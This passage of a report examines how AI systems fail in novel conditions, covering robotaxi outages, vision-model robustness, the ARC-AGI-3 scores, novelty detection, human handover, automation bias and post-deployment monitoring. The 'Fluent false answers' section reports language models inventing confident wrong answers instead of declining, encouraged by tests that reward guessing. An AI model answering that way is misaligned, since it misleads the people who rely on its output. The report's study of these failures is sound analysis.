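Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then updated the software of all its cars so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. These changes addressed power cuts, but the next two problems had other causes. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a firework display stranded dozens of the cars, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its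 service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

According to Waymo's own data, cited by Maxwell (2026) in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, the cars are still much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. A narrow system can be safer than people in ordinary conditions but still fail badly in unusual ones, when all its copies fail together.

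A general-purpose model with access to the news and the fleet's reports could have worked out that the whole district had lost power and suggested one decision for all the cars, but so could a human dispatcher. The fault lay mostly in a procedure that required a separate query for each junction, and in having too few people to answer.

### Do broader models cope better with novelty?

Computer vision offers an unusually clean comparison. In 2021 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions and can sort images into whatever categories a user describes. They compared it with a standard network that had learned only the categories in the test. Both scored the same on ordinary photographs:

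| Test pictures | Standard network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76% | 76% |
| Objects in unusual positions and places | 33% | 72% |
| Sketches | 25% | 60% |
| Photographs chosen because earlier networks got them wrong | 3% | 77% |

The last row is a little unfair to the standard network, since the test's creators chose pictures that had defeated a network much like it. CLIP had also seen many sketches on the web, so sketches were less novel to it. On handwritten digits, which were rare in its data, it scored only 88%, worse than a very simple method. Broad training seems to help mainly by making fewer things unfamiliar. When D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger classifier with much broader training, it averaged 56% on the pixelated pictures instead of 20%, but retrained copies still differed from one another far more than they did on the standard test.

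ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of novelty. Each of its environments is like a small video game on a coloured grid, and the system has to try out actions to learn the rules before it can complete a series of levels. The score also depends on efficiency:

score for a completed level = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)², up to 100%

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets only 25% for that level.

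When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A narrow system such as a vehicle detector cannot take the test, but these scores challenge any argument made in the spring that the leading models could not handle real novelty.

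However, the test is very different from a battlefield or a flooded street. The model always gets a perfectly clear picture of the grid, the game waits for its next move, and a wasted move loses only a few points. Perhaps most importantly, the model doesn't have to detect that the situation is new. In the field, somebody has to notice that first, and this step failed when the Air Force's recogniser got images from a new angle.

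### Fluent false answers

General-purpose models also struggle with unfamiliar questions, and often make up an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual tests encourage this. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, a model gains by guessing even when it is probably wrong. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined only 1%. The company's newer GPT-5 thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly (22%) but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined 52%.

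The difference between models was just as large on a test Artificial Analysis published in November 2025. When Gemini 3 Pro did not know the right answer, it gave a false one 88% of the time instead of declining. For the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, the figure was 26%. Questions about things that don't exist are especially risky. Kane and Chaudhry cite another 2025 test, in which models invented answers to such questions up to 94% of the time.

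These figures are old for this field, and the strongest models of December 2026 may do considerably better. But the figures do show that how much a model knows is a poor guide to how often it will invent something. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a similar problem in military trials, where planning tools still propose some options that make no sense and people have to catch them.

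A false paragraph can also be harder to catch than a false label. Cropsey, an Air Force official, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators of a system with a narrow use can question its results because they have a fairly good idea of what those results should look like. This is an advantage of narrow systems, but it depends on operators having the time and skill to question the results.

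### Detecting novel cases

A component that picks out novel cases for referral works better the less those cases resemble familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares dozens of methods for detecting novel photographs. The best reach an AUC of over 95% when the novel photographs look very different from the familiar ones, but only about 80% when they look similar.

Those figures sound better than they are. If the novelty scores of familiar and novel cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts that 10% of familiar cases go to a person by mistake, then:

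| AUC | Novel cases detected |
|---|---|
| 95% | 85% |
| 80% | 46% |

The insurance example used an assumed detection rate of 80% for novel claims. That rate is realistic for claims in the wrong language, but optimistic for new kinds of fraud that closely resemble honest claims.

Developers can also train several copies of a model and refer cases on which the copies disagree. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of the smaller classifier disagreed on 25% of ordinary pictures and 51% of pictures with objects in unusual settings. The copies were right on only 26% of the unusual pictures but agreed on 49%. So on at least 23% of those pictures both copies gave the same wrong answer, and comparing them would not have caught the error.

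Novelty detection can still be part of a system that works. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, withholds its prediction when a patient's data look too unlike its training data. After two emergency departments introduced it, the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17% (Boussina and colleagues, 2024). The study compared periods before and after the introduction, so other changes in the hospitals may explain some of the improvement, and it can't show how much is due to the novelty check.

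### Handing over to people

Many organisations rely on a person to take over when the system fails. The Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times said a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. Human control helps only if the person has enough time, has kept the necessary skill, and is willing to disagree with the machine.

People often have little time to take over from an automated system. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that people needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car, even though there was no emergency. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and 800 metres in the longest.

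Skill can fade without practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients were not assigned at random, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the fall.

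Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
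| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. People can also trust a system too little. The War Zone mentions a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could do anything useful. Training therefore has to show people where the system fails, because a general warning to be careful could still leave them trusting it too much or too little.

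The power cut in San Francisco showed that the number of remote staff is also a limit. Cummings, quoted by LexisNexis, wants the US government to require companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. That would help, although a company is unlikely to pay for a large staff that it rarely needs.

### Referring cases to a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is better suited to such peaks, since a company can rent more copies within minutes if the network still works. Some evidence suggests that it can also judge difficult cases. The San Diego researchers added a language model to COMPOSER. When the narrow model's prediction is uncertain, the language model reads the patient's notes and looks for other illnesses that could explain the symptoms. The combined system still caught 72% of sepsis cases, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose from about 23%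 to 53% (Shashikumar and colleagues, 2025).

Vehicles need a faster arrangement, and Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested one in simulations and on a small drone. A quick check compares a description of the scene with those stored for ordinary scenes. If the scene looks strange, a large language model judges whether it is dangerous. Until then, the drone flies only where it can still reach a safe fallback, such as a landing place. The quick check was better at detecting strange scenes than asking a large model directly. The experiments were small, and they don't show how often the large model would choose wrongly in real traffic.

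Referral also does not help with cases that look normal, such as the outdated database entry that led to the strike on the school in Minab.

### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring can keep failures from continuing for years, though it can't prevent the first ones. When Covid-19 reached the US in 2020, researchers compared the Epic model's alerts at 24 hospitals before and during the first wave. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. Staff can detect such a change without knowing which alerts are correct. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off that April.

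The model's other weakness was that it mostly detected sepsis after the doctors did. Counting alerts would not have revealed this. It had to be found by comparing the model's output with what happened to thousands of patients and when they were treated. Armies often lack the kind of records that hospitals have for making such a comparison.

In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner write that military algorithms fail where the data are dirtiest, testing falls short and the stakes are highest. The practitioners surveyed agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, which leaves armed forces relying heavily on testing by suppliers and by the units that already use the systems.
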